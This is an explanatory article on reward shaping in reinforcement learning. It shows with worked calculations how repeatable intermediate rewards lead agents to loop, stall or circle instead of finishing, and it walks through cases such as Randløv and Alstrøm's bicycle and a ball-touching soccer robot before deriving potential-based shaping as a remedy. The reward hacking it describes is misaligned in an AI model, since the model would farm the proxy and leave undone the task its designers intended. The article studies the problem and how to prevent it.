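# Positive intermediate rewards in reinforcement learning: how repeatable rewards keep agents from a distant goal

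## Rewards, discounting and why designers pay for partial progress

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error to collect as much numerical reward as it can. Engineers use it to train game players, robot controllers and language models. In many such tasks, the result the designer wants comes only after a long series of correct moves, which an untrained program almost never makes by luck. Designers therefore often add smaller rewards for progress along the way. These intermediate rewards can greatly speed up learning, but they can also produce a program that collects them repeatedly and never finishes the task. Never finishing may earn the most reward, so such a program need not be malfunctioning.

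### A corridor with an exit

Suppose a simulated robot starts at the left end of a row of eleven squares, ten steps from an exit on the rightmost square. The program that steers the robot is the agent, and the square the robot stands on is the state. On each step the agent chooses one of two actions, left or right. The left end is closed, so a step left from the first square leaves the robot where it is. After each action the agent receives a new state and a number, the reward, which the designer sets to 100 for reaching the exit and 0 for every other step. The agent's rule for choosing actions, such as always going right or tossing a coin on every square, is its policy.

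In chapter 3 of the field's standard textbook, Sutton and Barto (2018) call this kind of arrangement a Markov decision process. "Markov" means that the state contains everything about the past that affects the future. In the corridor, the robot's square is enough to describe the state, because how the robot got there doesn't affect what happens next.

An episode is one attempt at the task. It ends at the goal, at a failure or when a time limit runs out, and the robot then goes back to the start. Sutton and Barto model the end of an episode as entry into an absorbing state, which leads only to itself and yields a reward of 0 on every step, so that the same formulas cover tasks that end and tasks that go on forever. A robot that takes the exit therefore gives up any further reward it could have earned in the corridor.

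### What a distant reward is worth

The agent also needs a way to compare rewards that arrive at different times. Its return is the sum of its future rewards, with later ones weighted down by a discount factor γ (gamma), a number from 0 to 1. A reward t steps away counts γ^t times its face value. If the coming steps bring rewards r₁, r₂, r₃ and so on, then

return = γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

Sutton and Barto start discounting one step later, so that the next reward counts in full. This divides every return by the same γ, so it never changes which of two policies is better.

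The value of a state is the return that the agent can expect from that state if it follows a given policy. Under "always go right", a square d steps from the exit has the value γ^d × B, where B is the terminal reward, the payment for reaching the goal. With B = 100 and d = 10, a discount factor of 0.9 gives 0.9^10 ≈ 0.349, so the exit is worth 34.9 to a robot on the starting square. At γ = 0.99 the same exit at the same distance is worth 90.4. The gap widens quickly in longer corridors:

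| Steps to the exit | Worth of 100 at γ = 0.9 | Worth of 100 at γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90 | 99 |
| 10 | 34.9 | 90.4 |
| 50 | 0.5 | 60.5 |
| 100 | 0.003 | 36.6 |

A reward's discounted value halves about every seven steps of delay at γ = 0.9, and about every 69 at γ = 0.99. Agents with these similar discount factors therefore value distant rewards very differently. At γ = 0.9, the reward for reaching an exit 100 steps away has almost no value to the agent.

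Designers discount rewards partly for mathematical convenience. In a task that never ends, the total reward can be infinite, and infinite totals can't be compared. With γ below 1, the sum stays finite as long as the individual rewards are bounded. Discounting also makes a reward worth less the later it arrives. In one exercise, Sutton and Barto describe a robot that gets 1 for escaping from a maze and 0 at all other times, with no discounting. The robot doesn't improve however long it trains, and they ask the reader what has gone wrong. The corridor example suggests an answer. A robot that tosses a coin on every square to choose its direction will eventually reach the exit if there is no time limit, so its undiscounted return is 100, the same as that of a robot that walks straight there. At γ = 0.9, walking straight is worth 34.9 and wandering about 1.5. Another fix, which the same chapter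 describes as common for mazes, is to give a reward of −1 for every step before the escape.

### Why sparse rewards are hard to learn from

The corridor's rewards are sparse, meaning that the agent receives a nonzero reward only at the goal. The sums above take the exit's location as given, but the agent starts without that information. Until it first reaches the exit, every reward it receives is zero, which gives it no reason to prefer right to left, so it can only move at random.

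A robot that chooses each step by tossing a coin needs d(d + 1) steps on average to get from the closed end to an exit d steps away. That is 110 steps when the exit is 10 steps away and 10,100 when it is 100 steps away. Designers usually cap the length of an episode. With a cap of 1,000 steps, about three episodes in a thousand would reach the more distant exit, and the agent would learn nothing from the rest.

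In a plain corridor, a wrong step only delays the agent. *Efficient exploration with Double Uncertain Value Networks* (2017) analyses a harsher version, a chain of states in which one of two actions moves the agent forward and the other ends the episode. An agent that chooses at random has a 1 in 1,024 chance of making ten correct moves in a row, and less than a one in a million chance of making twenty. The number of episodes before the first reward therefore grows exponentially with the length of the chain. The paper treats this as a simplified picture of sparse-reward problems and compares it with *Montezuma's Revenge*, a video game in which a random player very rarely scores.

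Developers face the same obstacle when they train language models on mathematics. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) describes the usual scheme, in which a checking program gives 1 if the final answer exactly matches the correct one and 0 otherwise. A model that has almost no chance of producing the right answer may never receive a signal. *Long-Horizon Language Model Reinforcement Learning via Progressive Point Matching* (2026) notes that an attempt that solves dozens of subproblems and fails on the last stretch receives the same 0 as one that gets nowhere. In that paper's analysis, the number of attempts needed for training under sparse rewards grows exponentially with the number of intermediate points that a solution has to pass.

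### Paying for progress

Designers usually deal with a distant reward by adding earlier ones. In the corridor, the designer might give the robot a reward of 5 for reaching the middle square, or 1 for every step to the right. Rewards that arrive before the task is finished are called intermediate rewards, and adding rewards to a task's own reward to speed up learning is called reward shaping. *An information-theoretic perspective on intrinsic motivation in reinforcement learning* (2022), a survey, describes sparse tasks as almost impossible to solve by undirected exploration, and adding a dense reward, one given at many points along the way, as common practice. In *Computational Benefits of Intermediate Rewards for Goal-Reaching Policy Learning*, Zhai, Baek and colleagues (2021) observe that practitioners often pick out subgoals in hard tasks and attach a one-time reward to each.

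In 2016, Reddy and colleagues trained a simulated glider to gain height in columns of rising air, in episodes of two and a half minutes with a decision every second. They first rewarded the agent at the end of each episode for the altitude it had gained, with a large penalty for touching the ground, and it did not learn. It learned best when they rewarded it every second according to the speed and acceleration of the air rising around it. The trained glider climbed in spirals. Circling was the right behaviour because the task was to gain height rather than reach a destination, so a reward the glider could keep collecting did no harm.

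The word "shaping" comes from animal training, where it means reinforcing successive approximations to the behaviour the trainer wants. *Training Petting Zoo Sheep to Act Like Petting Zoo Sheep* traces the term's first use to the psychologist B. F. Skinner's article "How to Teach Animals". *A day of great illumination* (Peterson, 2004) reports that Skinner had studied the method in the laboratory before he first shaped an animal's behaviour by hand, in a Minneapolis flour mill in 1943. His best-known subject was a pigeon that he and his colleagues wanted to teach to bowl by swiping a wooden ball with its beak. They waited a long time for a swipe to reward and saw none, which is the same problem a reinforcement learning agent faces when rewards are sparse. So they rewarded anything that slightly resembled a swipe, at first perhaps just a look at the ball, and then only responses that came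 closer to a swipe. Within minutes the bird was bouncing the ball off the walls.

Skinner's trainer keeps raising the standard, so looking at the ball stops earning food once the pigeon has begun to peck at it. Reward shaping in software often omits this half of the procedure, and the reward function usually stays fixed. The robot gets a reward of 5 the first time it reaches the middle square of the corridor and, unless the designer has arranged otherwise, still gets 5 the thousandth time.

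Skinner also made the task harder by stages, and this may sometimes matter more than the extra rewards. Prakash and Buvanesh (2025), in *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, trained language models on a graph-search problem that the starting model never solved. They tried several recent methods, including some with dense rewards, but the models began to learn only when they added easier problems to the training set, with no change to the learning algorithm. They tested only one artificial task and had to write their own versions of several methods because the official code was unavailable, so the result is weak evidence that dense rewards fail in general. *Long-Horizon Language Model Reinforcement Learning via Progressive Point Matching* reports successful training with rewards for intermediate points on mathematics problems, though the success rate there was close to zero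 rather than zero, which makes learning easier to start.

### The advice against it

Sutton and Barto advise designers not to reward subgoals. They write that the reward should convey "what you want achieved, not how you want it achieved". In their example, a chess program should earn reward only for winning, because if it also earns reward for capturing pieces, it may find a way to capture them even if it loses the game. A designer who rewards captures because they usually help turns a method of winning into part of the objective.

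In a footnote, they recommend that designers put what they know into the agent's initial policy or its initial value function (its starting estimates of how good each state is) rather than into the rewards. If a designer starts the corridor agent off with high estimates for the wrong squares, experience will correct them, but it cannot correct a misplaced reward, because the rewards define the task. As the agent learns, it only gets better at collecting them.

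This advice is sound, but it suits chess better than a long corridor. Even two players who move at random finish some games with a checkmate, so they sometimes receive a reward for winning. In the harsher chain with twenty moves, an agent rewarded only at the end may need a million episodes to receive its first reward. Good starting estimates would help there, but the designer has to have them. (A good dense reward also takes work, because it requires computing the shortest path from the agent to its goal, according to the 2022 survey.) So designers still reward partial progress, and they need to distinguish the harmless rewards from the harmful ones.

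An agent can get stuck on a small reward because it has not yet found a larger one. *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) tests agents on a chain of 100 states, with a reward of 0.001 at the near end, beside the starting point, and a reward of 1 at the far end. The paper calls the small reward a "reward trap" because it discourages the agent from going anywhere else, and recommends a strong bonus for exploring. This bonus helps an agent that hasn't found the larger reward, but not one that has explored the whole chain and still gets a higher return by staying where it is.

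Two more of Sutton and Barto's exercises show where such a preference can come from. Adding the same constant to every reward changes no choices in a task that never ends, because every state's value changes by the same amount, but it can change choices in a task with episodes. If the corridor robot gets an extra 1 on every step, each step of delay earns it another 1, while the absorbing state beyond the exit earns it nothing. A reward of 5 on the middle square also encourages delay if the robot can collect it again by stepping off and back on. Reaching the exit earns 100 once but ends the chance to collect more 5s. Whether exiting or staying has the higher return depends on the discount factor, the size of the rewards and the distance still to walk.

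## When staying at a rewarded state beats walking to the goal

Suppose the designer of the corridor gives the robot a reward of r for every step it spends on a certain square. The exit is d steps away. Reaching it gives a reward of B and ends the episode, and the steps in between give no reward. The robot can stay on the square forever or walk to the exit, and which option has the higher return depends on how the return is defined. The calculation is simplest with Sutton and Barto's convention, which multiplies a reward t steps away by γ^(t−1).

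### The condition for staying

Staying forever earns

S = r + γr + γ²r + …

Multiplying S by γ gives the same series without its first term, so γS = S − r, which gives S = r/(1 − γ). Staying is worth 10r at γ = 0.9 and 100r at γ = 0.99.

Walking to the exit earns nothing for d − 1 steps and then B, so its return is G = γ^(d−1) × B. Zhai and colleagues derive the same expression for the value of a state when only the goal pays. The robot earns more by staying whenever S is larger than G, which rearranges to

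B/r < γ^(−(d−1)) / (1 − γ).

The robot has a reason to leave only if the ratio of the exit reward to the reward for one step on the square is greater than the right-hand side.

A designer might hope that the robot will collect r for a while and then finish the task. If it stays for n steps before it leaves, it earns r(1 − γ^n)/(1 − γ) on the square, and the walk that follows is worth γ^n × G. The total is

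(1 − γ^n) × S + γ^n × G.

This is a weighted average of S and G, so it can't exceed the larger of the two. If S is larger, each extra step of staying moves weight from G to S, so the best plan is never to leave. Even after a thousand steps on the square, the exit is still d steps away and staying offers the same future rewards, so if staying was better at the start, it is still better.

A robot that has almost reached the exit may also turn back. Suppose the square gives a reward of 5 per step, the exit gives 100, and γ = 0.99. Staying on the square is then worth 500. A robot one step from the exit would get 100 by leaving, but it would get a higher return by walking back to the square, even if the square were 161 steps away.

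### Laps and survival bonuses

In the corridor of the previous section, the robot earned 5 each time it entered the middle square, so it had to step off and back on to be paid again. A circuit of c steps that pays R at the end of each lap has the return

Rγ^(c−1) + Rγ^(2c−1) + … = Rγ^(c−1) / (1 − γ^c).

With c = 1, this is the formula for staying put. When γ is close to 1 and the lap is short, the value is about (R/c)/(1 − γ), so for a given γ it depends on R/c, the average reward per step of the lap. Knox and Stone's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward* calls such a path a positive circuit if its rewards sum to more than zero.

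From the middle square, the robot can go back and forth once in two steps or reach the exit in five. At γ = 0.9, going back and forth indefinitely is worth 23.7 and leaving is worth 65.6, so the robot leaves. At γ = 0.99, with the same corridor and rewards, the robot discounts later rewards less. Going back and forth is then worth 248.7 and leaving is worth 96.1, so the robot never leaves.

With the constant bonus from the previous section, every step earns r, including the steps of the walk, so the robot gives up nothing until it goes through the exit. The condition for staying becomes B/r < γ/(1 − γ), which does not depend on the distance to the exit. For leaving to be better, the exit reward must be more than 9 times the bonus at γ = 0.9 and more than 99 times at γ = 0.99. Designers often use this kind of bonus to reward survival. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026), which examines reward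 functions written by language models, warns that repeated per-step bonuses can favour longer attempts or a delayed finish.

A designer can accidentally create a repeatable reward by rewarding the level of progress instead of the change in it. A robot rewarded at every step for how near it is to the exit may collect the most reward by stopping one square short. *ViStep-RL* (Chen, Qin and colleagues, 2026) compared the two schemes on a model that works through multi-step visual tasks, such as reading text in a series of images and later naming the image that contained a given word. A checking program tracked the share of subgoals that the model had met. The cumulative scheme rewarded a subgoal again at every step after the model met it, while the incremental scheme rewarded it once, and losing and regaining it gave no net reward. The incremental scheme raised the share of fully completed tasks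 by 3.2 percentage points. The small gap is unsurprising because the model had a fixed budget of actions and the cumulative scheme still gave more reward per step the further the model got.

### An example with an oversized reward

Zhai and colleagues give an example in which the agent never leaves the rewarded state. Entering that state, which lies on the way to the goal, gives a reward of 100, and the agent can re-enter it directly from itself. Reaching the goal gives a reward of 10, and γ is 0.9. They compute values by synchronous value iteration, which starts every state at zero and then updates all states together in rounds. Each round sets a state's value to the highest total available from any one action, where the total is the immediate reward plus γ times the next state's value from the previous round.

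They write that the values converge by the second round and that the agent, choosing the action with the highest value, stays from the first round on. They are right about the behaviour, but the values take much longer to converge. Each round changes the rewarded state's value from V to 100 + 0.9V, which gives 100, 190, 271, 343.9 and so on towards 100/(1 − 0.9) = 1,000. After two rounds the value is less than a fifth of this limit, and it takes 44 rounds to come within 1 per cent of it. The agent still stays from the first round because staying is worth at least 100, while a step into the goal is never worth more than 10.

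With these numbers the agent would stay even if the goal were one step away, since the goal's reward would have to exceed 1,000 to make it leave. An intermediate reward ten times the goal's is an easy mistake to spot, though. The same paper advises designers to keep rewards for revisitable states small compared with the goal's, and cites the rewards used to train agents for the video game *Dota 2*, where a win earned 5, gaining gold earned 0.006 and gaining experience earned 0.002. The advice is reasonable, but whether a reward is small enough depends on how often the agent can collect it, how far away the goal is and how heavily the agent discounts future rewards.

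### How the required ratio grows with distance

If r = 1 and B = 100, the reward for reaching the exit is a hundred times the reward for a step on the rewarded square. At γ = 0.9, staying is worth 10. The exit is worth 10.9 from 22 steps away and 9.8 from 23, so the robot stays if the exit is 23 or more steps away. At γ = 0.99, staying is worth 100. The exit is also worth 100 from one step away but only 99 from two, so the robot stays if the exit is two or more steps away.

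The table shows the condition for other distances. The exit reward must exceed r multiplied by the entry, and the last column uses whichever discount factor makes the entry smallest.

| Steps to the goal (d) | γ = 0.9 | γ = 0.99 | γ = 0.999 | Most favourable γ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26 | 109 | 1,009 | 26 (γ = 0.9) |
| 50 | 1,746 | 164 | 1,050 | 135 (γ = 0.98) |
| 100 | 339,000 | 270 | 1,104 | 270 (γ = 0.99) |
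| 1,000 | 5 × 10^46 | 2.3 million | 2,717 | 2,717 (γ = 0.999) |

At a fixed γ, the required ratio grows exponentially with distance to the goal, by a factor of 1/γ per step. When γ is high, the growth is slow at first. At γ = 0.99, the ratio rises only from 109 at 10 steps to 270 at 100, but reaches 2.3 million at 1,000. A reward scheme that works on a short version of a task could therefore easily fail on the full version.

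No discount factor is best for every distance. A low γ makes the distant exit nearly worthless, and a high γ makes the endless stream of small rewards worth a great deal. The required ratio is 1 divided by γ^(d−1) × (1 − γ), so it is smallest where that product is largest. The derivative of the product with respect to γ is

γ^(d−2) × ((d − 1) − dγ),

which is zero at γ = (d − 1)/d. Putting this value into the condition gives a required ratio of

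d × (d/(d − 1))^(d−1).

The second factor approaches e, about 2.718, from below as d grows, so the ratio is close to e × d. Even under the most favourable discount factor, the goal reward must be nearly 2.7 times the total undiscounted reward the robot could collect in the time it takes to walk there. A goal reward of d × r would only replace the rewards the robot gives up during the walk, and the robot also gives up those it would have collected afterwards.

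At this most favourable γ, the ratio grows about in proportion to the distance, whereas at a fixed γ it grows exponentially. Choosing γ this way requires some knowledge of d, however, and the same γ must apply to the whole task. If a task has repeatable rewards at 10 and 100 steps from the goal, the best γ for the farther one requires a ratio of 109 at the nearer one, where 26 would be enough with its own best γ. Sowerby, Zhou and Littman (2022), in *Designing Rewards for Fast Learning*, treat the discount factor as part of the environment, so the designer can't lower it to make learning easier and can change only the rewards.

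The goal reward has to be so much larger than the repeatable reward partly because reaching the goal ends the episode. *AIXIjs* (2017), a software demonstration of reinforcement learning agents, includes a chain in which the agent can take a reward of 5 at any time and return to the start, or move forward N steps towards a reward of 100. The agent also returns to the start after the large reward and can earn it again. According to the paper, the agent should keep moving forward as long as N is less than 100/5, so a chain of six steps is well within the limit. If the large reward ended the episode, it would have to be more than 100 times the small one for an agent with γ = 0.99 to prefer the same six steps, but it is only 20 times as large. Training programs do restart the task after the agent reaches the goal, but the agent's return for one episode doesn't include rewards from the next.

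### Keeping the rewards negative

If every step gives a negative reward, an agent that stays put accumulates penalties indefinitely, so a goal that ends the episode is attractive even if reaching it gives no reward. Sowerby and colleagues tested such penalties on a chain of 60 states, in which the agent could only move left or right. Among the schemes with a separate reward for every state, the best one made all the intermediate rewards negative. They explain that this keeps the agent from finding those rewards more attractive than the goal.

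An agent can prefer a loop even when every intermediate reward is negative, as another of their schemes shows. The agent received −1 for each ordinary step, −0.7 for reaching a subgoal, which was every third state, and +1 at the goal. An agent walking forward averages −0.9 per step because every third step reaches a subgoal, while one that shuttles between a subgoal and the state next to it averages −0.85. The reward at the goal has to make up the difference, and the goal is 57 steps from the first subgoal.

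With a discount factor of 0.95, walking to the goal from the first subgoal is worth −17.03 and shuttling back and forth is worth −17.08, so walking is better by only 0.05. If the penalty at the subgoals had been 0.6 instead of 0.7, walking would have been worth −16.44 and shuttling −16.10, and the best policy would have been to shuttle forever. In the experiment, agents trained with the 0.7 scheme learned more slowly than agents with no subgoals at all. The small difference in value may be part of the reason, since an agent has trouble telling apart two actions with nearly equal values. The agents learned faster when subgoals closer to the goal gave higher rewards. Increasing the rewards this way also makes it less worthwhile to stay at an early subgoal, because the next one gives a higher reward.

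### What a time limit changes

Without discounting (γ = 1) or a time limit, no finite reward at the goal can outweigh a positive reward that the agent can collect forever. Even a reward of 0.001 eventually adds up to more. With a time limit, however, every return is finite.

Let the episode last H steps, with γ = 1. Staying to the end earns rH. Leaving when d steps remain earns r(H − d) + B, which is more if B is larger than rd. The required ratio B/r has therefore fallen from infinity to d. But the robot still does best by waiting until d steps remain, since it reaches the exit either way and each step of delay earns another r. With r = 1, B = 100, d = 10 and H = 1,000, the best plan is to stay for 990 steps and then walk to the exit, for a total of 1,090. Leaving at once earns 100. A designer who checked only whether the robot finished would not notice that it took 1,000 steps to complete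 a ten-step task.

Discounting doesn't remove the delay. If S is larger than G, each extra step on the square still raises the return, so the robot waits until the last moment it can reach the exit. It then leaves if the exit is worth more than collecting r for d more steps.

To wait until the last moment, the agent needs information about how much time is left. *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues, 2017) illustrates this with a two-state game. The agent can stay in the first state for a reward of 0 or jump to the second. The jump gives a reward of 1, but every later step gives −1. The best strategy is to wait until one step remains and then jump. The agent can learn this if its inputs include the remaining time. Without that input, the first state looks the same on every step, and the agent's best strategy is never to jump.

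A robot that has no clock and always makes the same choice on the same square must either leave at once or never leave. In the example above, leaving at once earns 100 and staying earns 1,000, so the robot stays. It would leave if the time limit were below 100 steps. A shorter limit can therefore break a loop, provided the robot still has time to reach the exit.

Pardo and colleagues also trained a simulated one-legged robot to hop as far as it could in 300 time steps. When its inputs included the remaining time, the robot learned to throw itself forward just before the limit, when a fall no longer mattered. Without that input and with γ = 1, it learned to stay in place and collect at least the bonus for staying upright.

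Many tasks have a time limit only to help training, and the designer wants behaviour that would make sense without one. For these tasks, Pardo and colleagues recommend that the learning algorithm include the estimated value of the last state when an episode times out, as if the episode had continued. They trained the one-legged robot this way with episodes of only 200 steps, and it learned to hop for at least a million steps.

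The same correction can create a loop where there was none. With γ = 0.99, r = 1, B = 100 and d = 10, leaving is worth 91.4. If time runs out after 50 steps and the algorithm treats that as the end, staying is worth 39.5, so a robot without a clock leaves. If the algorithm instead adds the value of the steps that would have followed, staying is worth 100, and the robot stays. The flaw is in the rewards, which make staying the better choice when there is no time limit. The short limit hid this flaw, and the correction exposes it by giving the agent an accurate estimate.

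### Loops that are optimal and loops the agent finds first

An agent may keep circling a small reward because the loop has a higher return than the goal. This is an optimal trap, and a perfect learner would stay in it too. In a learning trap, the goal has the higher return, but the agent found the loop first and hasn't learned that the goal is better. More exploration can free an agent from a learning trap, but in an optimal trap it only helps the agent find the loop sooner, so the designer has to change the rewards, the discount factor or the task.

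Khabibullaev and Dandekar (2026) tested a repeatable bonus directly in *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance*. They trained agents on small grids with a line of wall or lava across the middle, broken by a single opening. Each episode lasted at most 324 steps, γ was 0.99, and reaching the goal gave a reward of a little under 1. One of their schemes added a bonus for every step that reduced the agent's straight-line distance to the goal, with no penalty for steps away from it. Agents failed to learn the task in all 20 runs with this bonus, and after training they looped in nearly every episode.

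Khabibullaev and Dandekar calculate the return from the simplest loop, in which an agent moves back and forth between two neighbouring cells. Each lap takes six actions, because the agent has to turn round twice, and earns at most about 0.118. Repeated forever, the loop earns up to 0.118/(1 − 0.99^6), or about 2.0. They describe this as the same order of magnitude as the return for reaching the goal, which doesn't establish which is larger. A direct walk to the goal earns just under 1 for arriving and about 1 in bonuses on the way, so the two returns are nearly equal.

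The bonuses the agents collected suggest that staying in the trap was optimal and that the agents had learned the task as the rewards defined it. In episodes that ran out of time, they collected between 11.0 and 11.5 in bonuses before discounting. The two-cell loop yields at most 6.4 in 324 steps, so the agents had found loops that yield more. A total of 11 spread evenly over the episode has a discounted return of about 3.3, compared with less than 2 for walking directly to the goal.

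Learning traps are easiest to see in chains with a small reward near the start and a large one at the far end, which a randomly moving agent rarely reaches. *Exploration by Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (2018) puts the time such an agent needs to cross a chain of N states at about 2^(N−2) steps, which is more than 250 million for 30 states. *Success Probability of Exploration* (2016) cites a proof of similar growth for Q-learning, a standard learning method, when the agent usually takes the action it rates highest and occasionally picks one at random. Distance therefore worsens both traps, because it raises the ratio needed to make the goal worthwhile and lowers the chance that the agent ever discovers the goal.

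The remedy for a learning trap is better exploration. *Exploratory Gradient Boosting for Reinforcement Learning in Complex Domains* (2016) reports tests on a chain where going back gives a reward of 2 every time and the far end gives 100. The R-MAX algorithm clearly outperformed Q-learning with random exploration. R-MAX assumes that actions it hasn't tried are worth a great deal, so it tries them all before settling on the small reward.

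The same environment can be a learning trap for one agent and an optimal trap for another, depending on the discount factor γ. The 100-state "reward trap" in *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* has a reward of 0.001 at the near end and 1 at the far end. Neither reward ends the episode, so the agent can keep collecting either one. From the starting state, the near reward is one step away and the far reward is 98 steps away. With no time limit, the far end is the better choice when γ^97 is larger than 0.001, or when γ is above about 0.93. Staying at the near end is therefore a learning trap for an agent with γ = 0.99 but optimal for one with γ = 0.9.

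Khabibullaev and Dandekar also tested potential-based shaping, a bonus that leaves the best policy unchanged. They calculated the bonus from the length of the shortest open path to the goal. On the grid with a wall, 3 of 10 agents that could see only a 5 × 5 patch looped until time ran out and never learned the task. All 10 agents trained without the bonus learned it. The loops can't have been optimal, so the bonus had somehow helped trap these agents in a worse policy during learning.

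The failed agents collected more total reward in episodes that timed out (2.51 to 2.77) than in episodes that reached the goal (2.11 to 2.14), but reaching the goal yields more once rewards are discounted. A designer who looked only at the undiscounted totals would wrongly conclude that staying away from the goal was optimal. Khabibullaev and Dandekar suspected that the cause was a small positive reward that this kind of bonus gives on every step, even when the agent stands still. They shifted the bonus to make this reward negative, but 2 of 10 agents still never learned, and the researchers leave the cause open.

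## The bicycle that rode in circles, and a rule under which circling earns nothing

One of the best-known agents to get stuck on a repeatable reward rode a simulated bicycle. In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) wanted a program to keep the bicycle upright and ride it to a goal. They rewarded the program for approaching the goal, and it rode in circles. A year later, three other researchers published a rule for adding rewards under which riding in a circle earns nothing.

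### Learning to stay upright

*Hvordan lærer man en computer at køre på cykel?* ("How do you teach a computer to ride a bicycle?"; Randløv, 1998) describes how the agent first had to learn to balance. At each time step, the agent received the bicycle's lean angle, the first and second derivatives of that angle, and the handlebars' angle and turning speed. It then chose how hard to turn the handlebars and whether to shift its weight to one side. The only feedback was a penalty when the bicycle fell over.

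In the first 151 attempts of one run, the longest ride covered 7 metres. Forty agents fell an average of about 500 times each before they could stay up for 1,000 seconds. The simulated bicycle had a vertical front fork, which simplified the equations of motion but made the agent's task harder.

Randløv and Alstrøm used Sarsa(λ), a learning algorithm that estimates the return from each action in each state. After every step, it moves the estimate for the last action towards the reward that followed plus γ times the estimate for the next action. A fall usually results from bad steering some time earlier, so the λ (lambda) part applies each correction to earlier actions too. It weights the correction for each action by a trace that fades by a constant factor per step. Randløv gives a typical half-life of about 35 steps, which means a fall changes the estimate for an action taken 35 steps earlier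 half as much as the estimate for the last one.

### Circles around the starting point

Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded the agent for driving the bicycle towards the goal and did not punish it for driving away. The agent drove in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres. They pointed out that their reward function encouraged this.

The original passage, as quoted in Klassen's lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (2016), places these circles "around the starting point", though some later accounts place them around the goal. Geometry supports the original version if the reward was proportional to the distance gained. On each lap of a circle that doesn't enclose the goal, the bicycle gets nearer to the goal by twice the radius and moves away by the same amount. A lap with a radius of 50 metres would therefore earn as much as riding straight to a goal 100 metres away,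 and the bicycle could then ride another lap. On a circle centred on the goal, the distance never changes, so the bicycle would earn nothing for progress.

Circling near the start was probably not the best way to exploit this reward. A lap with a radius of 50 metres is 314 metres long, so the bicycle earns about a third as much per metre as it would riding straight at the goal. If riding straight were as safe as circling, an agent that discounts later rewards would do better to head for the goal first and circle once it got close.

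Balance may explain why the bicycle kept riding in circles. Randløv and Alstrøm note that circles of a certain radius are very stable on a bicycle. In a steady turn, the bicycle's inward lean offsets the turn's tendency to tip it outwards. At 10 km/h, a circle with a radius of 20 metres needs a lean of only about two degrees. An agent that had only just learned not to fall could ride a wide circle easily and also collect rewards.

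Randløv and Alstrøm report solving the combined task of balancing and riding to a goal. But Cook writes in *It Takes Two Neurons To Ride a Bicycle* that an earlier reinforcement-learning rider, apparently theirs, needed 1,700 practice rides and still could not ride in a straight line.

### A reward that the agent has to give back

A soccer-playing robot failed in a similar way. David Andre and Astro Teller rewarded it for touching the ball, because possession matters in soccer, and it learned to stay beside the ball and keep touching it. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) recount this case in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* and trace such failures to the form of the added reward. Both the bicycle and the robot were rewarded for making progress but not penalized for undoing it.

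Their remedy starts with a function Φ (phi), the potential, which gives every state a number. A designer might choose minus the distance to the goal, so that Φ rises as the agent gets closer. When the agent moves from state s to state s′, it receives the task's own reward plus

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

The agent gains reward when it moves to a state with a higher potential and loses reward when it moves back. The term "potential" comes from physics, where the potential energy an object gains or loses between two heights depends only on those heights, not on the route.

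The simplest test is an agent that moves back and forth forever between two cells. Let Φ be 0 in the first cell, where the agent starts, and 1 in the second. As in the previous section, the next reward counts in full and discounting starts with the one after it.

If the designer rewards only advances, the agent gets 1 for each step forward and 0 for each step back. At γ = 0.99, its return is

1 + γ² + γ⁴ + … = 1/(1 − γ²) ≈ 50.25.

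If the designer also subtracts 1 for each step back, the return falls to

1 − γ + γ² − γ³ + … = 1/(1 + γ) ≈ 0.50.

This is still more than zero because every gain comes one step before the matching loss, and discounting makes the loss slightly smaller. The potential-based form corrects for this by making the gain γ instead of 1. A step forward earns 0.99, and the step back loses 1, which discounting reduces to 0.99 when valued at the first step, so each lap is worth exactly 0.

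| Reward scheme | Step forward | Step back | Return at γ = 0.9 | Return at γ = 0.99 | Return at γ = 0.999 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advances only | 1 | 0 | 5.26 | 50.25 | 500.25 |
| Undiscounted difference | 1 | −1 | 0.53 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Potential-based | γ | −1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Subtracting reward when the agent retreats removes most of the problem, even without the factor γ. With the undiscounted difference, no path can earn more in shaping rewards than the highest potential minus the potential at the start. The remaining error matters only if differences in Φ are large compared with the reward for the goal. A reward for advances alone has no such limit, and its value grows tenfold between γ = 0.99 and γ = 0.999.

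Klassen gives a similar example without discounting. Each step along a row of squares earns −1, and reaching the goal earns 100. If every step in the right direction earns an extra 3, a step forward and a step back total 1, so the agent earns more by going back and forth forever than by finishing. If the designer also subtracts 3 for every step in the wrong direction, the two steps total −2, as they did before shaping.

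### Why the rule works for every path

Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, writes out the proof for a path of any length. Suppose the agent passes through states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on up to s_N. Its shaping rewards add up to

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The first bracket contains +γΦ(s₁), and the second, once multiplied out, contains −γΦ(s₁). These cancel, as do the terms for s₂, s₃ and every later state except the last. Mathematicians call this a telescoping sum. All that remains is

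γ^N Φ(s_N) − Φ(s₀).

In a task that never ends, the first term shrinks to zero as N grows if Φ is bounded and γ is below 1. That leaves −Φ(s₀), which depends only on where the agent starts. Shaping therefore changes every policy's return from that state by the same amount, so a policy that was better than another before shaping is still better by the same margin.

Klassen presents a proof about single actions instead of whole paths, using the Bellman equation. This equation sets the value of an action equal to its expected immediate reward plus γ times the expected value of acting as well as possible afterwards. Subtracting Φ(s) from both sides of the original task's equation gives the shaped task's equation. The value of every action in state s therefore falls by Φ(s), and the order of the actions stays the same. The values under any policy shift in the same way, so a policy that is nearly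 the best in the shaped task is also nearly the best in the original.

Ng and colleagues also prove a converse. If an added reward doesn't have the potential-based form, a designer who knows nothing more about the environment can't be sure that the best policy with the added reward is also best without it. According to Grześ, they proved this by constructing environments in which such rewards change the best policy.

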